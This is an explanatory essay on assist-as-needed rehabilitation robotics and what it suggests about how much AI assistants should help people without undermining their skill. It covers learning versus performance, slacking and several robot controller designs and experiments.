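# How Much Should an AI Assistant Help? Lessons from Assist-as-Needed Robotics for Preserving Human Skill

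## What assist-as-needed means and how skill is measured

Assist-as-needed means giving someone who is practising a task only the help they need to do it, and withdrawing that help as they improve. The idea comes from physical rehabilitation, where engineers have built it into robots that move a patient's arm or leg during therapy after a stroke or spinal cord injury. AI systems that write, code, calculate and diagnose raise a similar question for mental work: how much can a helper do before the person stops learning or practising?

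A stroke patient with a weak arm reaches for a target in therapy, and a robot attached to her forearm lifts it so that her hand gets there. A programmer needs a function that converts dates from one format to another, so he describes it in a line and an AI assistant writes one that works. Both people finish the task, but the finished task does not show who did the work. The robot may have made possible a movement the patient could not make at all, or it may have reduced the effort of a movement she could already make. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* counts both as robotic assistance. Similarly, the programmer may not know how to write the function, or he may know how and prefer to spend his time on other things. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a second-year hospital resident whose AI-generated note was flawless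 in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it when asked.

The patient's force and the robot's force combine into a single movement, an example of what engineers call shared control. Force sensors can help tell the two contributions apart. The programmer, however, handed over the whole job, and the finished code doesn't show what he could have written himself. To find out, somebody has to test him without the assistant.

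### Performance during practice, and learning

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with help available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it without that help. A retention test measures unassisted performance some time after practice has ended. Transfer is unassisted performance on a task that differs from the one practised.

The scores below, each out of 100, are invented. Two groups spend a month learning to write database queries, but only one has an AI assistant, which writes a complete query on request.

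| | Practised with full help | Practised without help |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice, no help | 40 | 40 |
| Last practice session | 90 (assisted) | 70 |
| Same day, no help | 55 | 70 |
| Retention test a week later, no help | 50 | 65 |
| Transfer to an unfamiliar kind of database, no help | 35 | 55 |

In the last practice session, the assisted group scores 90 and the other group 70. These scores alone could mislead a manager about whether the assistant is good for the staff, because the 90 includes the assistant's help. Without the assistant, the assisted group scores lower than the other group, and it still does a week later and on the unfamiliar task. The assisted group did learn to write queries better, since its unassisted score rose from 40 to 50, but it learned less than the other group.

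Psychologists have long distinguished learning from performance. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support retention and transfer, and performance as the temporary fluctuations that can be observed during or just after practice. Practice scores reflect both. Encouragement or feedback can raise a score for an afternoon, and tiredness or boredom can lower it, without much change in what the person will be able to do next month.

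Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, therefore call for a retention test that is delayed until the temporary effects have worn off and given to both groups under the same conditions. If one group in the table took the test with the assistant and the other without it, the earlier gap of 90 to 70 would probably return, and it would again be poor evidence of learning.

Practice scores can badly mislead a teacher. In an experiment by Landauer and Bjork that Schmidt and Bjork describe, the schedule with the highest scores during study led to the worst recall half an hour later. People saw a name once and then had to recall it three times during the study period. When the recall attempts came back to back, people got about 95% right during study and 33% right half an hour later. When four or five other items came between attempts, they got about 43% during study and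 41% later. Gaps that grew longer each time led to the best final score, 48%.

Tests of transfer can also give surprising results. In a study by Kerr and Booth, which Schmidt and Bjork also review, some eight-year-olds practised throwing beanbags at a target three feet away, while others practised at two and four feet. On a final test at three feet, the second group threw more accurately, even though it had never practised at that distance.

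Learning can also take place without showing in practice scores. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a classic experiment in which Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. Rats that never found food at the end of the maze made many errors. Another group found food there only from the eleventh day, and its errors then fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food all along. These rats had been learning the maze during the first ten days, although their errors had shown little sign of it. So a practice score, whether good or poor, doesn't prove how much was learned.

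Trainers and trainees are badly placed to notice any of this. Schmidt and Bjork point out that trainers often never see the later test, and that their employers may judge them by how trainees do in training. Trainees can misjudge their own learning too. In a study of people learning keyboard skills, learners most liked the practice schedules that taught them least. A software company has much the same problem as those trainers if it judges its assistant by how quickly and contentedly users finish their work.

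### Assist-as-needed, fading, slacking and guidance

*Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007) attributes the phrase "assisting as needed" to experienced rehabilitation therapists, who used it before it was applied to machines. They mean helping a patient through a movement with as little manual assistance as possible. In this practice, also called active assist exercise, the patient tries to make a movement and the therapist helps with whatever the patient can't do. Clinics have long used simple equipment for the same purpose, such as overhead slings, towels that slide on a table and swimming pools, all of which support some of a limb's weight.

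Assist-as-needed involves both helping and holding back. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) lists the reasons therapists give for helping: assistance stretches stiff muscles, lets patients feel movements they cannot yet produce, fits more repetitions into an hour, makes it safe to practise walking, and keeps patients motivated. One stroke patient told the researchers, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" The review adds that none of these reasons has been extensively tested scientifically. The reason for holding back is that the patient's own effort seems to be essential for changing the nervous system.

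In current engineering use, according to *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, the robot helps only when performance falls below an acceptable level. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable. Designers often do it with an error band, a range of normal error to which the helper does not respond, since even a healthy arm never traces quite the same path twice. They may also give the robot a forgetting factor, the fraction of its previous force that it carries into the next attempt when there is no error. (Models of human movement give the person one as well.)

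Fading is the planned reduction of help over time or as skill grows, as when a parent gradually raises a child's training wheels. An arm support called Therapy-WREX uses elastic bands to carry part of the arm's weight, and a therapist can remove bands as the patient gets stronger. Help can also fade on a fixed schedule, whether or not the person is coping. Assist-as-needed adjusts help to what the person can do, so help may increase again after a bad day.

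Slacking is a technical term for the reduction in a person's own effort when a helper will do the work, and it implies no blame. *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* explains that patients are, in effect, keeping their effort down, so they may learn to supply just enough force to complete the task while the device does most of the lifting. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer describe a version in which a patient pushes hard enough to trigger the robot's help and then passively "rides" it to the end of the movement. To a casual observer, this looks like a good repetition. Showing that slacking also reduces recovery would require separate evidence.

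The guidance hypothesis holds that frequent guidance improves performance during practice but makes the learner depend on it, so that performance falls when the guidance is removed. Schmidt and Bjork suggest that frequent feedback may become part of the task as the learner knows it, so removing it disrupts performance. *It Pays to Go Off-Track* emphasizes that learners who get plenty of outside correction may neglect their own sensations, and with them the ability to detect their own errors. Physical guidance adds a mechanical reason, since an arm steered by a robot behaves differently from a free one, and the patient may not be learning to control the free arm.

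Slacking and dependence on guidance are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. A learner can work very hard under close guidance and still depend on it. Asking her to try harder would then do little good, and she would need some attempts without guidance.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and not using it

When people worry that a helper will damage skill, they may have any of several outcomes in mind. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person already had, usually through disuse. Failure to acquire the skill in the first place is a different matter, for which medical writers have coined the name never-skilling. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) draws the same line with the term "upskilling inhibition", meaning that trainees get fewer chances to learn. The assisted group in the invented table is a mild case of this kind, since it had little skill to lose.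 (There is also mis-skilling, in which a person absorbs a helper's mistakes and takes them for knowledge.)

A single test without help may not distinguish a lost skill from one that was never learned. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, discusses two doctors who both fail to recognise a disease unaided, one because the knowledge has faded and the other because it never formed. In memory research, people relearn forgotten material faster than they learn new material, which suggests a way to tell the two doctors apart. Greengrass predicts that the same will hold for doctors who use AI, but nobody has yet shown this. Using a test taken before the help began would be simpler, where one exists. Never-skilling can also happen to experienced doctors. A senior physician who meets a rare presentation for the first time is a novice at that presentation, and Greengrass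 argues that doctors are likely to ask for the most help in such cases.

A person can also have a skill and not use it, which stroke researchers study under the name non-use. *Virtuous and Vicious Cycles of Arm Use and Function Post-stroke* (Ballester, Winstein and Schweighofer, 2022) defines non-use as the gap between what a patient can do when instructed and what she does when free to choose. To measure what patients can do, clinicians use tests such as the Fugl-Meyer, which scores impairment after stroke. Its arm section runs from 0 to 66, and higher scores mean less impairment. To measure what patients do in daily life, clinicians often use a motion sensor worn on the wrist.

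*Clinical value of assessing motor performance in postacute stroke patients* shows how far test scores and actual arm use can diverge. Two patients both scored the maximum of 57 points on the Action Research Arm Test, a standard test of what the arm can do, but sensors recorded 1,346 seconds of activity in the affected arm per hour of sitting for one and 326 seconds for the other. Yet the more active patient reported using the arm rarely, while the less active one reported using it almost as much as before the stroke. Although this compares only two people, it is a good reason to distrust questionnaires about how much anyone relies on a helper.

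The programmer who could have written the date function but chose not to is showing something like non-use. This choice is usually called cognitive offloading, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as delegating cognitive tasks to external systems or people, which reduces one's own engagement. Offloading doesn't necessarily mean a skill has been lost, and people have let calculators do long division without much regret.

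However, the choice may rest on bad information. Ballester and colleagues attribute non-use partly to failures with the weak arm soon after the stroke, which lead the patient to prefer the other arm even after the weakness has passed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) makes a similar argument about thinking, that people who never work alone do not learn what they can do. The paper treats persistence, or willingness to keep trying, separately from ability.

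Non-use can also lead to a loss of ability. According to Ballester and colleagues, an arm that gets enough daily use improves and so gets used more, while an arm that gets too little declines. Consistent with this, their re-analysis of a large therapy trial found that patients whose arm function after treatment was above about 3.5 on a five-point scale tended to use the arm more a year later, and patients below that level tended to use it less. Whether writing or programming has such a threshold is unknown.

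### How much help, and for what

The question is how much the helper should do now for a given person, task and goal, and how that amount should change.

The right measure of performance depends on the goal. If the patient is at home and thirsty, the goal is to get a drink, and a device that lifts her arm all the way has succeeded. The same is true of help for a programmer who has to repair a failing payment system at midnight. In both cases, assisted performance is the right measure, and by that measure the group with full help did better in the invented table. If the patient is in a therapy session, or the programmer is an apprentice, the goal is what the person will be able to do later, and only the retention and transfer rows count. A robot that moved a passive arm through perfect reaches would have failed at this goal.

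Often the goal is both good performance now and skill later. A patient relearning to walk has to practise without falling. Emken and colleagues expressed this as minimising a weighted sum of the person's error and the robot's force. The sum does not include later ability. It uses low force as a proxy, on the assumption that a person learns more when the robot does less. Greengrass proposes a similar rule in words for clinical AI, which should give enough support for safe care today and leave the doctor the work that maintains independent judgement. Neither rule determines what the balance should be. How much error a patient or a hospital should tolerate now for the sake of later skill depends on how much harm an error would do and how likely the person is to need the skill without help.

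If an assistant is always available, people will mostly not need to do long division unaided. But a doctor using an assistant still needs to notice when its diagnosis is wrong, and Greengrass argues that this requires her to be able to judge the evidence herself.

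## How an assist-as-needed controller decides how much to help

Emken and colleagues derived a rule for how much force a robot should use to help someone learn a movement, and tested it on people walking on a treadmill. A light robot attached to the lower left leg pushed the leg upward during each forward swing. Healthy people step too high at first, but over tens of steps they learn to pull the leg down against the push. The researchers call the push a virtual impairment because it simulates the effect of an injury. The same robot helped by pulling the leg down, which cancelled part of the push.

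### Deriving the rule

Three forces matter on each step: the impairment I, the robot's help R, and the extra muscle force u with which the person responds. Upward forces count as positive, so useful help is negative. The leg behaves roughly like a spring of stiffness K, and the three forces together produce the error e, which is how far the step is above the desired height:

K × e = I + R + u

In the model of the learner, the muscle force on each step is a fraction of the force on the last step, minus a correction for the last error:

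next u = f_H × u − g_H × e

Here f_H is the person's forgetting factor, and g_H measures how strongly the person reacts to an error. Because f_H is less than 1, the person's force shrinks whenever the error is zero. This models slacking, which *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (2026) describes as slow and automatic.

The robot's force on the next step should make the following cost as small as possible:

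cost = ½ × (next e)² + ½ × λ × (next R)²

The number λ sets the price of robot force relative to error. If only error counted, the robot would push as hard as it took to get a perfect step, and if only force counted, it would do nothing. One extra newton from the robot moves the leg by 1/K centimetres, so the cost reaches its minimum when

next e / K + λ × next R = 0, which means next e = −λ × K × next R

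The robot has to apply its force before anyone can measure the next error, so the rule needs a prediction. Putting the learner's equation into the spring equation gives one:

K × next e = next I + next R + f_H × u − g_H × e

No sensor in the experiment measured u directly, but the spring equation for the current step supplies it, as u = K × e − I − R. Substituting this, and the condition for minimum cost, leaves an equation with only one unknown, the robot's next force:

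next R = f_R × R − G_R × e + c_R × (f_H × I − next I)

The three constants all have the same denominator:

- f_R = f_H / (λK² + 1)
- G_R = (f_H × K − g_H) / (λK² + 1)
- c_R = 1 / (λK² + 1)

The first two terms have the same form as the learner's equation. The robot carries over a fraction f_R of its last force and corrects for the last error with gain G_R. The formula for f_R, the robot's forgetting factor, includes the person's forgetting factor because the rule has to allow for how much of the person's force will fade before the next step.

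The third term is a feedforward term, which responds to the impairment itself without waiting for an error. When the push begins, this term makes the robot immediately cancel a fraction c_R of it, about 53% with the values used in the experiment. The researchers could include this term only because they had programmed the impairment and knew its size. Nobody has such a measurement for a stroke patient. Emken and colleagues suggest that a clinical robot might instead begin with stiff guidance that keeps errors small.

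### Why the robot has to let go faster than the person

If λ is positive, the denominator λK² + 1 is greater than 1, so f_R is smaller than f_H. The robot therefore withdraws its force faster than the person relaxes.

In earlier work with ten walkers, the researchers had measured average values of K = 3.0 N/cm, f_H = 0.76 and g_H = 0.80 N/cm. They set λ at 0.1, which makes λK² equal to 0.9 and f_R equal to 0.76 / 1.9, or 0.40. Suppose the person and the robot are each pulling with 10 N when the error reaches zero. If both forces simply fade for three steps, the person will still be pulling with 4.4 N and the robot with only 0.6 N. The leg starts to rise again, and the person has to do most of the work of bringing it down. With an f_R of 0.90, the robot would still be pulling with 7.3 N.

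When λ is zero, the controller puts no penalty on robot force. f_R then equals f_H, and the robot cancels all of the predicted error. This leaves no error in the learner's equation, so the person's force fades away. For f_R to be as high as 0.90, λ has to be negative. Since 0.76 / 0.90 is 0.844, λK² must be −0.156 and λ about −0.017. With a negative λ, the cost function rewards the robot for using more force.

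No designer would choose a negative λ on purpose, but one who set the forgetting factor by hand might well choose 0.90. That value looks safe because it is below 1, so the help fades when errors are small, and the combined system of person and robot is still stable.

A simplified calculation shows how the forgetting factor affects the division of work. It leaves out the feedforward term and gives the person and the robot the same error gain, 0.8 N/cm. (The formula for G_R gives 0.78 when λ is 0.1, so 0.8 is close for the first case.) If the impairment stays constant, the forces eventually stop changing from step to step. For each centimetre of remaining error, the person then supplies 0.8 / (1 − 0.76), or 3.3 N, and the robot supplies 0.8 / (1 − f_R), which is 1.3 N when f_R is 0.40 and 8 N when it is 0.90.

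| Simplified model, constant impairment | No robot | f_R = 0.40 | f_R = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impairment countered by the person | 53% | 43% | 23% |
| Impairment countered by the robot | 0% | 17% | 56% |
| Impairment left over as step error | 47% | 39% | 21% |
| Robot's share of the total correction | 0% | 29% | 71% |

The robot whose help fades slowly produces the smallest errors, so a therapist who looked only at step height would prefer it. But with that robot, the person does less than half of what she would do alone. The exact percentages depend on omitting the feedforward term. Restoring it raises the robot's share at f_R = 0.40 from 29% to about half.

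### The treadmill experiment

Ten healthy people aged 23 to 39 took part. The push on the leg peaked at about 6% of body weight, enough to disturb a step without causing a stumble. Each person walked 100 steps against the push without help, then 100 steps with the push off to undo what they had learned, and then 200 steps with both the push and the robot's help.

The researchers tested how much people had learned by switching the forces off without warning on single steps. Someone who has learned to pull down against the push keeps pulling for a moment after it stops, so the leg steps too low. This after-effect is a brief test of unassisted performance because it shows what the person was preparing to do with their own muscles.

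People's first errors were much smaller with the robot's help than without it. The help then declined as people adapted, but it never reached zero, for two reasons. First, a rule that minimises a mixture of error and force settles on a compromise that leaves some of each. Second, people's steps vary naturally, and the robot kept responding to this variation as if it were a failure to cope. After-effects were somewhat smaller than after unassisted practice, though with ten people the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.30).

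The researchers then added an error band. They measured how much each person's step height normally varied and set the band at three standard deviations on either side of the average, wide enough to hold 99.7% of ordinary steps. The standard deviation averaged 1.3 cm, so a typical band reached almost 4 cm up and down. For small errors well inside the band, the rule reduces to

next R = f_R × R

With f_R at 0.40, this leaves about 1% of the original help after five steps. The controller's response to error returns gradually towards the edges of the band, so the help doesn't start abruptly. With the band in place, the help faded to zero for all ten people, returning briefly when someone's steps strayed near an edge. As before, after-effects did not differ significantly from those after unassisted practice.

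So the robot's help made early practice less erratic. With the error band, people seem to have learned about as much as they did alone, with no sign that they learned more. One weakness of the comparison is that everybody practised without help first, and the researchers relied on the 100 washout steps to erase that experience.

Four of the ten people then walked with f_R set to 0.90 and no error band. Once the forces had settled, the robot cancelled 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the impairment. In the last case, it pulled the leg down harder than the impairment pushed it up. The after-effects of learning disappeared because the walkers had little left to adapt to and had not learned to counter the push with their own muscles.

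This supports the prediction that f_R must be smaller than f_H, but the evidence comes from only four people, whose results vary widely. One possible reason is that f_H varies between people. Its standard deviation in the earlier group was 0.21, so some people may have a forgetting factor above 0.90, and the robot would still have reduced its help faster than they reduced their effort. The researchers used group averages throughout, and they note that measuring each person's values might make the help fit better.

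Emken and colleagues call the rule optimal only in the sense that it minimises their cost function. They chose that function and the value of λ, 0.1, by judgement, and the method does not show that this value is best for learning. In simulations, a smaller λ made the robot react so strongly to errors that it never reduced its help, while a larger λ allowed large errors.

The treadmill experiment also differs greatly from clinical rehabilitation. The walkers were healthy and adapted within minutes, whereas recovery from a stroke takes months and may involve weakness, stiffness, fatigue and loss of sensation, none of which the model includes. The researchers ask whether the same equations could describe change from one therapy session to the next, but don't answer this. They also point out that gradual exposure to an impairment slows adaptation. If large errors are harmless, a robot that exaggerates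 them may teach faster than one that reduces them.

### Waiting for failure, and adjusting between attempts

Most rehabilitation robots have no model of how their user learns, so their designers have to infer how much help the user needs from what the sensors can measure. Ödemiş, Baysal and İnci (2025) reviewed 51 assessment methods for the arm and hand in *Patient performance assessment methods for upper extremity rehabilitation in assist-as-needed therapy strategies*. They found that the most common measure is tracking error, the distance between the limb and the path it should follow. Error is easy to measure and to calculate with, but they warn that it can mislead, because the error may be small only because the robot is helping.

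One way around this is to let the patient try alone first. A hand robot called HWARD leaves the patient free to move for a fixed time, then moves the hand if the task is still unfinished. This unaided attempt tests what the patient can do. Other designs described by Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer start helping when the patient's force, speed or muscle activity crosses a threshold. Crossing it shows that the patient has begun to try, but the patient can then stop trying and "ride" the robot. With a timer, a patient who does nothing still gets the whole movement after a short wait. In both designs the trigger controls when help starts, and something else has to determine how strong it is.

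Other controllers adjust the help after each attempt. *Review on Patient-Cooperative Control Strategies for Upper-Limb Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* describes this as the main way of tailoring help to the patient. A typical rule is

next P = f × P + g × e

where P is some setting of the robot, e is a measure of how badly the attempt went, and f is again a forgetting factor. A version for MIT-MANUS, a robot for arm therapy, adjusted its stiffness and the time allowed for each reach, so that the task was less demanding for a more impaired patient. The ARM Guide, which moves the arm along a rail, used the patient's top speed to set how strongly a motor drove the arm along.

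In the MIT-MANUS version, the forgetting factor, f, was 1, which means no forgetting. A run of perfect attempts then leaves the help unchanged, and the patient may never find out whether she still needs it. With f below 1, the help declines until errors reappear. Pneu-WREX, an arm robot for stroke patients, uses a forgetting factor below 1 for this reason.

A controller proposed for an ankle brace does the same job with very simple arithmetic. It counts how often the foot slapped the ground in the last five steps. If there were no slaps, the brace becomes less stiff by a fixed amount, and if there were more than two, it becomes stiffer in proportion to their number. One or two slaps leave the stiffness unchanged, so they effectively fall within an error band.

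When help depends on performance in this way, researchers can also use a record of the help to track a patient's effort. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* reports that the robot's help for two patients did not increase over five trials. If they had been slacking, their movements would have become less smooth and the robot would have helped more. This check is sensible and can show whether effort fell or held steady, but it can't show whether either patient could have done more from the start.

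### A controller trained on a simulated patient

The rules so far contain constants that somebody has to choose. *AR3n* (Pareek, Nisar and Kesavadas, 2023) replaces some of this tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually settles on those that bring the highest rewards. In *AR3n*, the program controls a robot that guides a pen along a shape. It uses the tracking error over the last half second to set the strength of the pull back towards the path.

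The reward falls as error and the robot's force increase, much like the treadmill's cost function with its sign reversed. It also falls when the strength of the help changes abruptly, which keeps the pull smooth. The researchers still had to choose the weights of these three parts by trial, so the judgement that went into choosing λ now goes into choosing the weights.

Training required too many attempts to do with real patients, so the program trained on a simulated one. The simulated patient has one force that moves the pen along the path, a weaker one that pulls it back to the path, and a random "wind" that pushes it off course and changes about once a second. Training took about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer.

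Eight healthy people then traced shapes with their non-dominant hand while the cursor moved in the opposite direction to the hand. Four had help from AR3n, and four from a conventional controller that pushed back only when the pen left a fixed error band. Three of the AR3n group made significantly smaller errors in an unassisted trial after practice than in one before it, and nobody in the other group did. The fourth AR3n user had started with the lowest error of all eight.

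People in the fixed-band group tended to move along the edge of the band, where the robot kept them on course with little effort on their part. People can therefore slack when they can rely on the help at the edge of an error band. In the treadmill experiment, the band surrounded each person's own average step and the help faded inside it, but someone content to practise near the edge could perhaps have relied on the help in the same way.

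The result for AR3n is encouraging, but we can't conclude much about lasting skill from four people in each group and a test minutes after practice. A more basic problem is that the simulated patient's own forces do not weaken when help arrives or grow with practice. The program could learn to use little force, but it had no chance to learn that people relax when helped. Emken and colleagues' equation for the learner includes this tendency from the start.

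### Person and robot as players in a game

Game theory can account for how the person responds to help. *Rehabilitation as a Game* (Parodi, Viola and colleagues, 2025) models a reaching movement as a game between two players who push the same hand. Each player tries to minimize a penalty for missing the target, arriving too fast, and using force. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower their penalty by changing only their own force.

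In this game, a person who dislikes effort does best by slacking if the robot will bring the hand to the target anyway. The remedy is to change the robot's objective so that it heavily penalizes the robot's own force. The researchers write that the robot "must be lazier than the patient". This resembles the condition that f_R be smaller than f_H, since both compare the robot's setting with the person's. But the forgetting factor governs how fast help fades from one attempt to the next, while the penalty on effort governs how the person and the robot divide the work within the game.

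Parodi and colleagues compared a "lazy" robot with a "generous" one, whose controller penalized force a hundred times less. A healthy person reached for targets 10 cm away with each robot. The lazy robot used less force, and the person's movements were more curved and irregular. The researchers propose starting patients on the generous setting and moving them gradually to the lazy one, but in this experiment they tested only those two settings.

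The controller in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (Hafs, Farr and colleagues, 2026) models the interaction as a game and estimates the person's priorities as it goes on. It looks for the priorities that best explain the person's recent movements and forces, such as how much they care about avoiding error compared with saving effort. It then predicts what the person will do next and plans the robot's force accordingly. A single assistance setting between 0 and 1 shifts the robot's priorities from saving its own effort to saving the person's.

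In a test of the controller on 30 people wearing a powered wrist exoskeleton, a far larger group than in most of this work, people used less force and less muscle activity when the assistance setting was higher. That is useful for a factory worker who lifts heavy parts all day, but in therapy it would be slacking, and the therapist would want a setting near the low end.

A robot can also give less help than the task requires. Drnach and Ting (2019), commenting on an earlier game-theoretic controller, suggest that it could allow some error so that the person has to work harder to finish, or even oppose the person by pushing the hand away from the goal. Patients may not accept this, since some of them greatly value being able to complete a movement at all.

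### Leaving the judgement to a therapist

In *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2025), the therapist assesses the patient's need for help. The patient and the therapist each hold a robot arm, and the therapist's robot reproduces the patient's movements. When the therapist pushes against it with more than 10 N, the system adds a point to the path the patient's robot follows in the next round. The path bends towards the therapist's points and elsewhere stays close to the patient's habitual movement.

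The therapist thus corrects only a few places, such as the corners of a rectangle. These corrections change the path, but not how stiffly the robot holds the patient to it. The system also learned to predict the therapist's corrections from the patient's errors, and could then make them without the therapist.

Two able-bodied members of the laboratory acted as therapist and patient, with an elastic band hindering the "patient". The robot needed less corrective force than with a conventional controller, and the movement was smoother than when the therapist's pushes went straight to the patient's arm. These results show that the system works mechanically, but its main advantage would be an experienced therapist's sense of when a patient is tired, discouraged or not trying. Testing that would require real therapists and patients.

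### Separating low effort, low ability and a change of mind

*Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy* (Kim, Moon and Choi, 2026) describes a controller that measures effort more directly. Force sensors record how hard the person is pushing, and the controller uses the part of that force that points along the path. It then sets two gains, one for the robot's help and one for how much the person's force moves the device. Every hundredth of a second, it predicts the next fifth of a second and chooses both gains again.

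One healthy participant followed a moving target around a circle while contributing too little, then an appropriate amount, then too much. The gain on the robot's help fell from 0.68 to 0.43 to 0.38, and in the last stage the robot slightly resisted the movement. So the controller at least adjusted its help in the right direction as the participant's effort changed.

The researchers also tested the new controller on an artificial record of someone slacking, in which the person's contribution dropped to 45% for ten seconds, and compared it with two older designs. A controller driven by error alone raised its help almost at once, which kept the error small and hid the drop. A controller with a forgetting factor responded more slowly but ended up doing much the same. The new controller put the person's share of the work at 0.28, compared with 0.60 and 0.54 for the older designs. The researchers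 take this as a sign that it represents the slacking more openly.

There are reasons to be cautious about that comparison. The figure includes the gain that the controller applies to the person's force, so lowering the gain lowers the figure even if the person's effort stays the same. More importantly, the new controller also increased its help when the contribution fell. The slacking came from a recording, so nobody was there to start trying harder. The experiment shows that a controller can track low effort, but not that it reduces slacking.

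Even a good measure of force doesn't show why a push is weak. The person may be relaxing, may be unable to push harder, or may have decided to move somewhere else. In that third case, a robot that pulls her back to the planned path is working against her. *Attribution-Gated Joint Estimation of Intention and Capability* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second and third possibilities by adding sensors for muscle activity.

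The controller treats steady pressure against the robot as evidence that the person has a new goal, and changes the path. If the person's muscles are active but produce less turning force than they should, the controller treats this as evidence of reduced ability and increases the help. It weights the two explanations using a number between 0 and 1, which stays near 0.5 when the evidence is weak.

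Nine healthy people lifted loads to different heights without telling the controller which height they intended. The average tracking error was 0.017 radians (about one degree), compared with 0.041 radians without the division of credit and 0.127 radians for a conventional controller with a fixed path. When the participants were tired, the controller lowered its estimates of their ability and helped more.

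The same measurements might also help to identify slacking. A tired person and a relaxing person both produce little force, but the relaxing person's muscles are quiet, so the model would estimate that their ability is unchanged. The trials varied height, load and fatigue, though, but not willingness to try. Sweat, hair and small shifts in position also affect the muscle sensors' signal, and Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer note that the sensors need recalibrating for every session.

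| Controller | What it senses | What it changes | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emken and colleagues | Error in step height | Helping force on the next step | 10 healthy walkers |
| HWARD | Whether the patient finishes in time | Whether the robot moves the hand | People with chronic stroke |
| MIT-MANUS, adaptive version | How well the patient starts and completes reaches | Stiffness and time allowed | Stroke patients |
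| AR3n | Last half second of tracking error | Strength of the pull to the path | 8 healthy people, 4 of them using AR3n |
| Parodi and colleagues | Hand position and speed | Helping force, given a price for effort | 1 healthy person |
| Hafs and colleagues | Movement and the person's force | Helping force, given an assistance setting | 30 people |
| Hou and colleagues | Therapist's pushes and patient's recent paths | Path for the next round | 2 able-bodied laboratory members |
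| Predictive controller against slacking | Force along the path and tracking error | Separate gains for robot and person | 1 healthy person |
| Li and colleagues | Movement, muscle activity and force | Path and helping force | 9 healthy people |

The newer controllers in the table measure more than the older ones, but their tests have mostly involved healthy people and single sessions. In their review, Ödemiş and colleagues likewise found that researchers had tried only 15 of the 51 methods on patients, and only four of those in trials with a comparison group. None of the 15 used muscle or brain signals, probably because the equipment takes too long to set up in a busy clinic. Most common among the 15 were methods based on position error, despite the risk of crediting the patient with the robot's work.

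## Laboratory experiments on effort and learning under physical guidance

An arm robot can take over a movement while the patient is still trying to make it. *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues, 2008) showed this in 11 people at least six months after a stroke. The study compared two versions of one controller, only one of which let the robot's help fade when errors were small.

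### Who was lifting the arm

The robot, Pneu-WREX, is an air-powered exoskeleton that holds the patient's forearm. It is soft enough that patients can push it off the intended path and see the results of their mistakes, but this softness makes it harder to hold up a heavy arm. Lifting a relaxed arm took about 40 N, and a simple spring as soft as the robot would have let the hand sag by 37 cm.

The controller maps the patient's weakness by estimating how much force the patient is failing to supply at each of 120 points on a grid covering the space in front of them. When the hand drops below the target, the controller raises its estimates for nearby points and the robot lifts harder.

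For the fading version, the researchers added a term that constantly lowers the estimates near the hand. To set the rate of decay, they asked pilot participants to stay limp and raised the rate until the robot could no longer bring the arm to the target. They then chose a rate at which it still could, so even the fading version would complete the movement for a patient who did nothing.

In the main test, patients followed a cursor back and forth 20 times between two targets 30 cm apart at chest height. With the decay term switched off, the robot's upward force rose slowly until it matched the force needed to hold up a limp arm, even though the patients had been moving actively from the start. By the last two movements, the robot was carrying nearly 100% of the arm's weight for both mildly and severely impaired patients.

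With the decay term on, the robot's help levelled off at an amount that was greatest for the most severely impaired patients and fell steadily as Fugl-Meyer scores rose. Patients who could do more of the lifting themselves therefore did so.

Without decay, as with a forgetting factor of 1, the robot keeps the force it has added once the hand is back on target. Each time the patient eases off slightly and the hand drops, the robot permanently takes on a little more of the weight.

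The researchers also repeated the test after telling patients to relax for the first five rounds and then begin moving. Both versions of the controller quickly took up the weight of the relaxed arm. Once the patients began to move, the fading version reduced its support, and reduced it more for those who were less impaired. The other version kept lifting as much as before.

Both versions kept the hand close to the target. The average error at the end was under 2 cm with decay and even smaller without it, so only the record of the robot's force showed whether the person or the robot was doing the lifting.

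Wolbrecht and colleagues inferred effort from this force and did not measure muscle activity. That inference seems fair for a slow movement with an arm of known weight. It is also consistent with their finding no significant effect of decay in the sideways direction, where the arm needed little force and the person had little work to leave to the robot.

This doesn't mean the patients would have been better off without a robot. In a separate test with seven targets spread across a wider area, reaching them without help was so hard that the researchers asked for only one attempt at each. With help, all 11 people reached every target three times.

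### Walking with a robot and with therapists

People also do less work when a robot moves their legs. In 2006, Israel, Campbell, Kahn and Hornby compared two ways of helping people with incomplete spinal cord injuries walk on a treadmill. In one, a robot moved their legs along a fixed pattern, and in the other, therapists helped by hand. According to Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, people used 60% less energy with the robot. The gap narrowed when Israel and colleagues asked them to try as hard as they could in the robot, which suggests that the gap came partly from how people responded to the robot and to their instructions.

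A later comparison, *Kinematic muscular and metabolic responses*, also found that people with spinal cord injuries consistently used more oxygen when therapists helped them walk than when robotic devices did, although its sample was small. Their steps also varied more with therapists, while the exoskeleton produced much the same step every time.

People may be able to feel that they work less in a walking robot. In another comparison, people with spinal cord injuries used energy at about 1.7 times their resting rate in the robot and 2.8 times with manual help on a treadmill. They rated how hard they were breathing and working at 0.5 with the robot and 3.7 with manual help.

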